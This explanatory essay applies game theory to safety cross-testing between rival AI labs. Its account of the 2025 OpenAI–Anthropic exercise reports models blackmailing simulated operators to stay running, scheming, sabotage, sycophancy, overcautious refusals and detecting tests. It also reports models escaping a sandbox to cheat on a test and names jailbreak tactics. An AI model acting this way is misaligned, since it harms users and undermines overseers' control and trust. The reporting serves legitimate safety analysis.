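# Designing safety cooperation between AI rivals that survives mutual suspicion and defection

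## Why rivals might cooperate on safety, and what holds cooperation together

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems can cooperate on safety by helping one another find and fix dangerous faults. They can warn each other of misuse, share research on how models fail, or go as far as cross-testing, in which each company runs its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, tried cross-testing in 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane cited airlines as a precedent and saw no need for a waiver from antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves. US senators Jim Banks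 and Adam Schiff had nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data.

Such cooperation is fragile because the partners remain competitors. A company that opens its models to a rival for testing gives that rival a chance to copy them, and if the rival reports no problems, the company can't be sure how thoroughly it looked. Governments that limited their weapons by treaty faced similar problems, and much of the theory of mistrust comes from studying their conflicts. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when two suspicious rivals will keep an agreement that neither can enforce.

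### Two labs that test each other every quarter

Suppose two rival labs, A and B, agree that each may test the other's models every quarter and should report whatever it finds. A's testers designed their tests around failures they had already seen, so B's testers will probably catch some faults that A's would miss. A also learns from the faults it finds in B's models, because the two labs train their systems in similar ways. Each lab also has a reason to help the other prevent serious accidents, since an accident at either would expose both to public anger and pressure from regulators.

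The risks come from the same access. B's staff see where A's model is weak, collect its outputs, and could publicize its worst behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a binding testing agreement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, and the terms they discussed suggest what labs fear. The draft covered only models already on sale, and each side promised to keep none of the other's data, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

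Either lab could violate the arrangement in at least five ways:

- It could supply an unrepresentative model, with extra safety training or stricter filters than the version its customers use. The rival's clean report then describes a product that nobody buys.
- It could withhold findings, reporting the trivial faults and keeping quiet about a serious one.
- It could train on the rival's tests, so that its next model passes them without behaving any better elsewhere.
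- It could copy abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of the rival's.
- It could publish selectively, announcing the other model's failures and leaving out its own.

These forms of defection differ in how much the defector gains and how much evidence they leave. Distillation takes many queries, which the lab hosting the model can count. If B never reports a finding, nothing on A's side would reveal it.

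### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Suppose first that a lab does better by violating while its rival complies than it would if both complied. In this example, each lab's payoff for a quarter covers everything it cares about, including both safety and profit. A lab that violates alone gets T = 5, and its compliant rival gets S = 0. If both comply, each gets R = 3, and if both violate, each gets P = 1.

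| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A violates** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. A does better by violating whether B complies (5 against 3) or violates (1 against 0). B reasons in the same way, so both violate and each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had complied. In a single quarter, this conclusion depends only on the order T > R > P > S, not on the particular numbers.

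Labs that expect to deal with each other again have to weigh future payoffs, so the sizes of the payoffs matter too. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a lab gives next quarter's payoff relative to this quarter's. It reflects both the lab's impatience and the chance that the arrangement will end before then. If a lab values next quarter's payoff at 95% of this quarter's and sees a 90% chance that the arrangement will last until then, its δ is about 0.86.

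Now let both labs follow the harshest simple rule: comply until anyone violates, then violate for good. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. Assume that each lab sees every violation as soon as the quarter ends. A lab that always complies can then expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A lab that violates now collects T once and P in every quarter after that:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

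Complying is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying through by (1 − δ) and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the numbers above, this is 2/4, or 0.5. A lab that cheats gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later quarter, and at δ = 0.5 all the later quarters together count as much as the present one. At δ = 0.9, steady compliance is worth 30 and cheating now is worth 14. The threat to break off is also credible, because once B has stopped complying, A does best to stop as well.

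The formula shows what makes cooperation harder to sustain. Raising the reward for cheating from 5 to 9 raises the threshold to 0.75, and a prize big enough to decide the whole race would push it toward 1. If both labs could do tolerably well without each other, so that P were 2, they would need a δ of at least 0.67, because a cheat would lose less when cooperation ended. Less frequent testing also weakens cooperation. A δ of 0.8 per quarter is ample, but the same lab testing once a year has a δ of 0.8⁴, about 0.41, which is too low for the threat of ending cooperation to deter cheating. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found a similar effect in a model of two AI firms that choose how fast to develop. The longer a firm's internal progress stays hidden, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it becomes to sustain restraint.

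A high δ makes cooperation possible but not certain. If A expects B to violate every quarter whatever happens, A's best reply is to violate every quarter too, and the same goes for B. Mutual violation is therefore an equilibrium at any discount factor, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own conduct. Two patient labs that would both benefit from decades of honest testing can keep violating simply because each expects the other to.

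### When suspicion is the only obstacle

Perhaps cheating does not pay even in the short run. If an undetected fault in either lab's model could ruin both, a lab may prefer honest testing to anything it could steal. Change the payoffs to R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0:

| | B complies | B violates |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A violates** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

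Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's example of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. A lab that is sure its partner will comply does so too, without any threat of punishment, but one that expects a violation protects itself by violating. A's choice therefore depends on p, the probability it assigns to B complying. A's average payoff is 4p from complying and 3p + (1 − p) from violating, so A complies only if p is at least 1/2.

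Writers on AI competition disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favor racing to artificial general intelligence, and rejects it, arguing that they may overrate the prize and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states are in an assurance game because a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each would rather hold back, provided the other does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms care only about profit, but a disaster would end the profits of both, so the answer depends on the level of risk. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, much as in the assurance game. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium.

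In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model match 604 AI risks involving several actors to six games that might describe them. Each risk fitted about three games on average, which somewhat overstates the ambiguity because they told the model to be inclusive. Their examples put capability races under the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices under the stag hunt. Cross-testing resembles both. A lab gains little by withholding a finding that might prevent a disaster for both labs, but it may gain a lot by copying the other's abilities, so the game they are in probably depends on which violation they have in mind.

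The prisoner's dilemma becomes more like an assurance game when the labs meet repeatedly. Suppose each lab chooses between just two plans, the trigger strategy and always violating. At δ = 0.9, two labs on the trigger strategy get 30 each, and two that always violate get 10 each. If one lab follows each plan, the violator gets 14 and the trigger player gets 9. These payoffs are ranked as in an assurance game, so a lab should choose the trigger strategy if it sees at least a 1 in 17 chance that the other will too. At δ = 0.6 it needs a chance of at least 1 in 2, and at exactly 0.5 it needs certainty. Cooperation can therefore withstand more suspicion when the labs are more patient, and almost none when δ is just above the threshold of 0.5.

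### How two willing partners fail

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled what happens when each side is unsure which kind of partner it faces. A player is either willing, with the preferences of the assurance game, or hostile, with those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player knows its own type but not the other's. Kydd defines trust as the probability a player assigns to the other being willing.

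Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, restate the simplest version and show that cooperation needs enough trust on both sides. Suppose both labs are willing to cooperate and B is certain that A is willing, but A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is hostile, and B knows this. Even if A assumes that a willing B would comply, A expects 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 from complying and 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 from violating. A therefore violates, and B, anticipating this, violates too. Each gets 1 although both wanted 4, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Even enough trust doesn't guarantee cooperation, because mutual violation is still an equilibrium.

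Cooperation is easier when one lab goes first. If A opens its models and B sees this before deciding, a willing B will reciprocate. A's expected payoff from opening is then 4p, compared with 1 from starting with a violation, so A needs a p of only 1/4. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that above such a level of trust, mutual violation is no longer an equilibrium, as long as the second party rarely misreads the first one's move.

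Over several rounds, however, a hostile lab can behave well at first to gain access to something more valuable later. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that willing parties can still identify each other if they are more prepared than hostile ones to take risks to cooperate. Both types lose equally when a partner exploits them, but only the hostile type gives up a gain by complying. There should therefore be some level of first-round stakes at which willing parties will risk complying and hostile ones will prefer to cheat. Hostile parties will comply as camouflage if the stakes are too low, and willing ones will not take the risk if they are too high. Kydd held in a later book that a suitable level exists no matter how deep the initial mistrust is.

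People in a laboratory did much worse than that. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) had 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, play a two-round version for money. In the second round, willing players earned $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for exploiting a cooperator, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone, so the break-even probability was again 1/2. Intermediate stakes worked best, as Kydd had predicted. But even at those stakes, when each player had a one in three chance of being willing, pairs who were both willing failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time. The best rate in any condition was 54%, when the chance of a willing partner was two in three. Pessimism explains some of this. In one high-trust condition, cooperating in the first round was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65, yet many willing players defected.

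The percentages from students who could not speak to each other should not carry over to two companies with lawyers and a shared history. But deep suspicion between companies is probably also harder to undo than the theory implies. Talk alone would not remove it, since a hostile lab would make the same promises as one willing to cooperate.

Researchers disagree about how often real failures are of this tragic kind, in which both parties are willing to cooperate. Kydd thought they made up a small share of conflicts, and that the share shrinks as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that when the parties meet repeatedly, such failures can be common even if the parties very rarely misread each other.

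### What the threshold takes for granted

The threshold of 0.5 applies only if the labs don't know which quarter will be their last. If both knew that the arrangement would end in December, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the final quarter, so both would cheat then, whatever had happened before. Cooperating in the quarter before that couldn't prevent this, so both would cheat in that quarter too, and the same logic applies to every earlier quarter back to the first test. Cooperation on these terms therefore requires that another quarter might always follow, even if the chance is well short of certain.

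The calculation also leaves out the labs' other dealings with each other. They compete for customers and staff and may face each other in court, and a dispute over any of these can change what each gains from complying or give one of them a reason to withdraw.

The strongest assumption is that both labs observe perfectly, seeing every violation promptly and never seeing one that did not happen. Yet if B's tests of A's model come back strangely clean, the cause may be a doctored model, a real improvement or a bug in B's own software. A may not know that B is suspicious. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call the first problem misperception, which is misreading the other side's action, and the second misunderstanding, which is uncertainty about what the other side has perceived. They separate both from mistrust, which concerns what the other side wants. A lab following the trigger strategy would permanently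 end an honest partnership if it misread one clean result.

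## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tried to test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have completed one round of cross-testing. In June and July 2025, each company ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on August 27. They discussed a binding contract for further tests in 2026, but do not appear to have signed one by early December of that year.

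### How the 2025 exercise worked

OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 when the reports came out, and newer models have since replaced all six tested models, so the scores now matter mainly as a record of what two rivals could find out about each other.

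The access was close to what any customer could buy, and neither company gave the other an unreleased model. OpenAI (2025) reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, the interface that outside programs use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models because they would have interrupted the tests.

Each company chose its own tests. OpenAI ran its usual ones with few changes. These measured whether a model follows its developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around its safety training), how often it makes up facts, and whether it schemes by cheating or lying to reach a goal. Anthropic focused on long simulations in which a model might help a criminal, encourage a deluded user or act against the people overseeing it.

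### What OpenAI found in Claude

In one test of instruction-following, OpenAI put a password in the model's hidden instructions and then tried many ways of extracting it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 all got a perfect score of 1.000. In a second test, a user pushed against a developer's instructions over several turns, and the Claude models kept to the instructions slightly better than o3. OpenAI warned against strict comparisons on this second test because its testers had developed the conversations by attacking particular models and then replayed them on the others, so Claude may have had weak points that nobody probed.

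For the main jailbreak test, OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, such as by translating it into another language. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models failed most often when a harmful request was put in the past tense, as if it were about history. But after reading many of the failures, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from its automatic grader, which made more mistakes on the Claude models. One prompt asked what a landlord could say to keep families, old people and people with disabilities out of an apartment building. Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Opus 4 described lawful ways to screen tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure. If OpenAI had published only the raw scores, it would have blamed its rival's models for a gap caused largely by grading errors.

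OpenAI also asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less often, and gave more correct answers but also more false ones. On a test of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Which company's models looked safer therefore depended on how heavily a tester counted refusals against a model.

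To test for scheming, OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each. It had designed the tasks with the testing organization Apollo Research to tempt a model to cheat. In one, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that breaking the promise would bring a much better result. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on schemed more. Overall, the two companies' models showed almost no difference. Some models detected that they were being tested, which may have changed how they behaved.

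OpenAI also noticed that Opus 4 often deceived without using any words for deception. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote the plan out in its reasoning, where a monitor could read it.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an online summary of Anthropic's report, Anthropic used agents built on its own Claude models to generate thousands of simulated interactions. An investigator agent also ran 50 open-ended audits of each model, with about 100 turns per audit. Anthropic's researchers built further scenarios by hand in which a model could choose to leak documents or blackmail someone.

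The models differed most seriously on misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more likely than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users synthesize drugs, develop biological weapons and plan terrorist attacks. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests* reports that a direct request was usually enough, and that a model that had started to help generally continued. Every model from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to stay in operation when it had a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

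Anthropic's researchers judged OpenAI's o3 better aligned than their own Opus 4 on most measures. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to endorse a simulated user's delusions after initially pushing back. The Claude models succeeded more often at subtle sabotage, though the researchers attributed this mainly to greater general ability. Their main complaint about o3 was excessive caution. It refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. The researchers found no model "egregiously misaligned", but they were somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy (agreeing too readily with users) with every model except o3.

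Anthropic admitted that its methods could have favored its own models. Claude models summarized and scored much of the output. Most tests also sent OpenAI's models text in a format that didn't follow OpenAI's advice for developers, which may have put its reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests required the tester to write the first words of the model's answer, which OpenAI's API doesn't let outsiders do. A company testing a rival's models through the API that customers use therefore can't run every test it runs on its own models.

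### What one round can show about the partners

Both companies published findings that reflected badly on their own products, and OpenAI corrected an error that had made Anthropic look worse. This is good evidence that competitors can test each other fairly when little is at stake.

The exercise is weaker evidence of what the companies would do with more valuable access, because neither had much to gain from cheating. If Anthropic had supplied a doctored model, OpenAI could have bought the ordinary version and compared the two. Paying customers could already collect the models' outputs for distillation, so neither company needed a testing agreement to do that. The payoff from cheating (T) was probably not far above the payoff from mutual cooperation (R), and may have been below it. Kydd's theory of reassurance implies that even a hostile partner would have behaved well at such low stakes,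 so each company learned little about how the other would treat a real secret.

Withholding a finding, on the other hand, would have been easy, so the absence of any known violation doesn't establish that there was none.

The exercise was also a single, voluntary round with no penalty for a breach. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by cheating. If they complied, either they had little to gain by cheating or they cared about something beyond the round, such as their reputations or the chance of further tests. OpenAI wrote that it hoped the exercise would illustrate a way to evaluate safety across the industry. That fits the second explanation, but a company might write that in either case.

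Anthropic and OpenAI removed one source of suspicion by releasing their results together. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) describes the publication as simultaneous. Neither company had to publish its rival's faults and then wait to see how the rival would respond. If Anthropic had gone first, OpenAI could have matched its tone or answered a harsh report with a harsher one.

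How much the companies gained is harder to judge. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems it was already working on. OpenAI put more value on the unfamiliar scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing, and on outside confirmation of its own results. In a passage VentureBeat quotes, Anthropic made a stronger case for sharing, arguing that no single research team could explore all the useful ideas for such tests. The less the companies gain from testing each other's models, the less either would fear losing its partner in a longer agreement.

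The companies did not run a second round soon after. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access over a terms-of-use dispute that both companies called unrelated to the tests, according to a repost of Techzine's article.

### The contract the two companies discussed in 2026

The companies returned to the idea in 2026, this time involving lawyers and discussing a binding agreement. Each would have run a series of tests on the other's models, again through an API, to look for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. 华尔街见闻 takes these details from The Information's report, which relied on people familiar with the matter.

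The Information places these talks before the run of security incidents involving OpenAI's technology, so the companies were not simply reacting to those incidents when they considered a contract. In the best known incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, two of its models broke out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They did so to cheat on an internal test, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

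The main change from 2025 was a legally enforceable contract, which can deter cheating even in a single round because the injured party can sue. In the running example, a lab gains 2 by violating while its partner complies, so the penalty times the chance of proving the breach must exceed 2 to outweigh that gain. The penalty would have to exceed 4 if A could prove a breach half the time, and 20 if A could prove it only one time in ten. A penalty of 20 is more than six quarters' worth of mutual compliance.

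The promise not to keep the other side's data is probably one of the hard cases, because A can't see whether B has deleted the answers it received. A contract gives A the right to complain if B keeps them, but A would still have no evidence that B had done so.

The Information's headline described the companies as nearing a deal, and 华尔街见闻 presented them as still in talks. The claim that the deal collapsed comes from later commentary. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote on September 24 that the deal had "quietly died". Ehsan relied on a summary by The AI Daily Brief, which said the companies had abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan nevertheless discussed legal liability and distillation as obstacles. These are plausible difficulties for any cross-testing agreement, but they are Ehsan's inferences, not reports of what the negotiators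 said.

The reason the companies did not complete the deal is still unknown. They may have distrusted each other, trusted each other but disagreed about the terms, or turned to other work. The episode therefore doesn't show whether cross-testing is closer to a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

### Musk's proposal to test models before release

Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX, has proposed a much more ambitious arrangement. In an interview *The Economist* published on July 23, 2026, he suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security. They would also give one another a week or two of early access to new models, so that "competitors can keep each other honest". Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Musk wanted the government to act only if one company flagged a security problem and the company responsible was not working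 to fix it. Musk wanted the system to start immediately and thought even six months would be a long delay. He recorded the interview before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

Musk returned to the idea in September at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. EFE's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) reports the speech alongside other industry leaders' warnings about the dangers of AI. Musk named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese AI companies as possible participants, according to 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026). He compared current practice to companies grading their own homework and argued that competitors who found a problem would raise the alarm. The companies could begin without waiting for a new regulator. 东方财富网's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026) reports that Musk spoke by video and considered Chinese participation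 essential.

| | 2025 exercise | 2026 draft contract | Musk's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | Leading US and Chinese developers |
| **Models** | Already released | Already on sale | Not yet released |
| **Commitment** | Voluntary, one round | Legally binding, a series of tests | Voluntary, with government as a last resort |
| **Result** | Both companies published reports | No completed deal reported | No agreement announced |

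Testing before release lets a developer fix or hold back a dangerous model before the public has it. It also goes beyond the companies' existing cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association where Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities and threats but not unreleased models. xAI is not a member.

The same change raises the reward for cheating. A rival that tests an unreleased model learns what it can do before customers know, and could adjust its own products or prices before the release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released models in the month before Musk's interview was published, so new rounds of testing could come quickly. Frequent testing helps against a violation that benefits a lab only until the next round exposes it, such as supplying a doctored model, but it does little against a lab that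 takes something of lasting value in one round.

A larger group also makes cheating harder to trace. When two companies test each other, there are two pairings of tester and developer. With the five American companies that Musk named, there would be 20, before any Chinese company joined. If details of a new model then turned up in a competitor's product, the model's developer would have several suspects, and each could blame the others.

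Musk's argument relies on competitors wanting to find faults, and they probably would. But a competitor also profits when a rival has to delay a release, which gives the rival a reason to doubt even an accurate warning. If the two can't agree, Musk's plan would hand the dispute to the government, though he told *The Economist* that officials without deep technical understanding would find it hard to know whether a model should be released.

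Musk would also have to cooperate with a personal adversary, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The two have been fighting in court and in public over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Asked about this, Musk said they would talk if they had to.

### How the other companies responded

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have publicly accepted or rejected Musk's proposal. The warmest response came from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, who called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to the coverage that Ehsan cites. His praise does not commit Microsoft to opening its models.

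Other statements from the same weeks can be mistaken for replies to Musk's summit speech. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development and third-party evaluation before Musk spoke. 澎湃新闻 reports that Musk reposted Amodei's essay with approval, then explained that he was endorsing its warning about serious risks, not its whole plan. Altman also backed stronger safety measures in general terms. OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which it described to Claims Journal, had also begun before the speech.

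Those three companies had also discussed an industry standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Working together carries legal risk. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes an antitrust suit in which four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business agreed to slow development.

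Judging by their dealings with independent evaluators, the companies have become more guarded about what outsiders may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could make public, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. In 2025 the two companies had let each other publish detailed examples of their models' failures, but those models were already on sale to the public.

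## How mistakes turn reciprocity into retaliation

Tit for tat is milder than the trigger strategy because it lets a partnership recover from a violation. A player complies in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. If B violates this quarter, A violates next quarter, and A returns to complying the quarter after B does.

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments whose results the political scientist Robert Axelrod published in the early 1980s. Axelrod invited people to submit programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as in the two-lab example, and every program played every other. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Tit for tat won both. Axelrod argued that it won because it never violates first, punishes violations at once, and forgives as soon as the other side complies again.

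That victory depended partly on the conditions. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*, recovered the original programs and reran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns, and a more elaborate variant, which can break out of long feuds, won most of the others. They then added a 1% chance that any move would be switched to its opposite. Tit for tat lost its lead, the variant finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat, and the average rate of cooperation fell from 75% to 65%. Knight and colleagues admit that this test is slightly unfair, since many entrants would have written different programs if Axelrod had warned them about errors. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, also found that tit for tat's success depended on the tournament's design, the payoffs and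 how the winner was chosen.

### What one mistake does

Suppose both labs follow tit for tat and A violates by accident in the second quarter.

| Quarter | A | B | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Complies | Complies | 3 | 3 |
| **2** | Violates by mistake | Complies | 5 | 0 |
| **3** | Complies | Violates | 0 | 5 |
| **4** | Violates | Complies | 5 | 0 |
| **5** | Complies | Violates | 0 | 5 |

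In quarter 3, B punishes the accident while A copies B's earlier compliance. In quarter 4, A punishes B for that punishment. The labs keep alternating like this, each averaging a payoff of 2.5 per quarter instead of 3, until one of them makes another mistake.

The next mistake may end the feud or make it worse. If the lab due to retaliate complies by accident, both labs have complied and cooperation resumes. If the lab due to comply violates by accident, both have violated, and both keep violating until another mistake returns them to the feud.

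Let ε be the small chance that a lab makes a mistake in any quarter. When both labs are complying, a mistake by either one starts a feud, so the chance of a feud starting is about 2ε. During a feud, the chance of returning to mutual compliance is about ε, and so is the chance of sinking into mutual violation. From mutual violation, the chance of going back to the feud is again about 2ε. In the long run the labs must enter each condition as often as they leave it. They therefore spend half their time feuding, a quarter complying together and a quarter violating together. Each lab is the violator in half of the feuding quarters, so all four outcomes are equally common, and the average payoff is

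(R + S + T + P) / 4 = (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25.

*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same formula. Two labs that each tossed a coin every quarter to decide whether to comply would also average 2.25.

The long-run average is the same however small ε is, but rarer mistakes delay the decline. If each lab errs in 5% of quarters, the expected payoff is about 2.57 in the tenth quarter and 2.37 in the twentieth. If each errs in 1% of quarters, the expected payoff is still about 2.8 after five years. Two very careful labs could use tit for tat for some time without losing much. A new testing arrangement, with unfamiliar software and vague rules, would probably produce mistakes in more than 1% of quarters.

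### Two kinds of error

Suppose A's engineers connect B's testers by mistake to a version of a model with stricter filters than the one customers use. A discovers this while checking its logs. This is an implementation error because A broke the agreement without meaning to, and both labs can agree that it did.

Now suppose B's test software sends so many requests that A's servers slow it down, as they would for any heavy user. B's tests stall for several days just before a deadline, and B concludes that A is obstructing them. A's staff see an ordinary rate limit and don't know that B is angry. This is a perception error, because A complied but B believes it did not.

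The same accident can lead to either kind of mistake, depending on whether the parties agree about what happened. Boyd and Mathew (2021), who study how reciprocity could have evolved, treat a violation as a perception error if the violator believes it complied. If A never noticed that it had supplied the wrong model, it would see B's retaliation as an unprovoked attack, just as it would after the rate limit.

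Boyd and Mathew argue that such disagreements are common in real partnerships, although nobody has measured their rate. Contracts leave many situations uncovered, and people tend to read unclear facts in their own favor. Boyd and Mathew also cite a sample of 92 joint ventures, of which only 32 were still operating after seven years. That figure is weak evidence about misunderstandings, because companies also close joint ventures that have served their purpose or lost money.

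### Generous tit for tat

One way to stop feuds is to let some violations pass. A lab following generous tit for tat always complies after its rival complies, and complies with probability g after a violation. If both labs follow this strategy and lab A violates by mistake, lab B forgives it with probability g. If B retaliates instead, A has the same chance of forgiving B, and the retaliation continues until one of them forgives. With g = 1/3, a mistake leads to two acts of retaliation on average, and about 13% of mistakes lead to five or more.

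Generosity works against both kinds of error because the forgiving lab doesn't need to know what really happened. B can overlook the slow tests without learning that a rate limit caused them.

A lab that forgives too often makes cheating profitable, however. Suppose first that B plans to cheat once and then comply. B gains T − R now. Next quarter A retaliates with probability 1 − g, which costs B R − S. If B values the next quarter as much as this one, cheating doesn't pay as long as

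(1 − g)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or g ≤ 1 − (T − R) / (R − S).

B could also cheat every quarter. It would then get T whenever A forgives and P whenever A retaliates, so A must keep gT + (1 − g)P at or below R. That gives g ≤ (R − P) / (T − P). The most that A can safely forgive is the smaller of the two limits:

min{1 − (T − R) / (R − S), (R − P) / (T − P)} = min{1/3, 1/2} = 1/3.

At a forgiveness rate of exactly 1/3, B breaks even by cheating once, gaining 2 and then facing a two-thirds chance of losing 3. Labs that discount the future must forgive less often, because punishment comes a quarter after the gain. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the maximum forgiveness rate falls to about 0.26.

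Larger tournaments support moderate forgiveness. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) drew on 195 strategies for 45,600 tournaments and found none that did well under all conditions. In tournaments where up to 10% of moves went wrong, the winners tended to forgive around half of the violations against them, while some winners of tournaments without errors never forgave. A lab that deals repeatedly with one known rival can take the general lesson but should not copy the exact rate of forgiveness, because the tournament winners had to do well against many opponents, including some they could exploit.

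### Contrite tit for tat

If a lab knows it made a mistake, accepting the punishment without hitting back is more reliable than hoping for forgiveness. Contrite tit for tat does this by tracking each lab's standing. A lab complies unless it is provoked, meaning that it is in good standing and the other lab is not. It loses its good standing if it violates without provocation, and regains it by complying.

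In the example of the wrong model version, A loses its good standing in quarter 2. In quarter 3, A complies while B retaliates, and B keeps its good standing because A provoked it. In quarter 4 both comply, and the retaliation ends. Over quarters 2 and 3, each lab gets 5 once and 0 once, for a total of 5 instead of 6.

B doesn't have to decide whether A's mistake was honest, because faking a mistake would leave any lab whose δ is above 2/3 worse off. If A supplied the wrong model on purpose and then pretended to be sorry, it would gain 2 in the first quarter and lose 3 in the next. In cross-testing, A might make amends by letting B run an extra set of tests while giving up its own tests of B's models for a quarter. An apology that involved no loss for A would not deter pretense.

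Contrite tit for tat fails when the labs disagree about who did wrong. Suppose both labs follow it and the rate limit slows B's tests in quarter 2.

| Quarter | A | B | What A thinks | What B thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | Complies | Complies | All is well | A obstructed the tests |
| **3** | Complies | Violates | B broke the agreement | A is being punished |
| **4** | Violates | Complies | B is being punished | The matter was closed, and A has broken the agreement again |
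| **5** | Complies | Violates | The matter was closed, and B has broken the agreement again | A is being punished |

The labs alternate as they would under ordinary tit for tat, again averaging 2.5 each. Each would make amends if it thought it had committed a breach, but neither does. Boerlijst and colleagues describe the same sequence and conclude that contrite tit for tat cannot last in a population where players misread each other.

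Contrite tit for tat relies on public information about each player's standing, as *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) points out. In the rate limit case, each lab has its own record of who is in good standing, and the records conflict. Boyd and Mathew solve this by letting a third party rule on what happened. If both labs accept the ruling, they have a common record again, and the lab found at fault can make amends.

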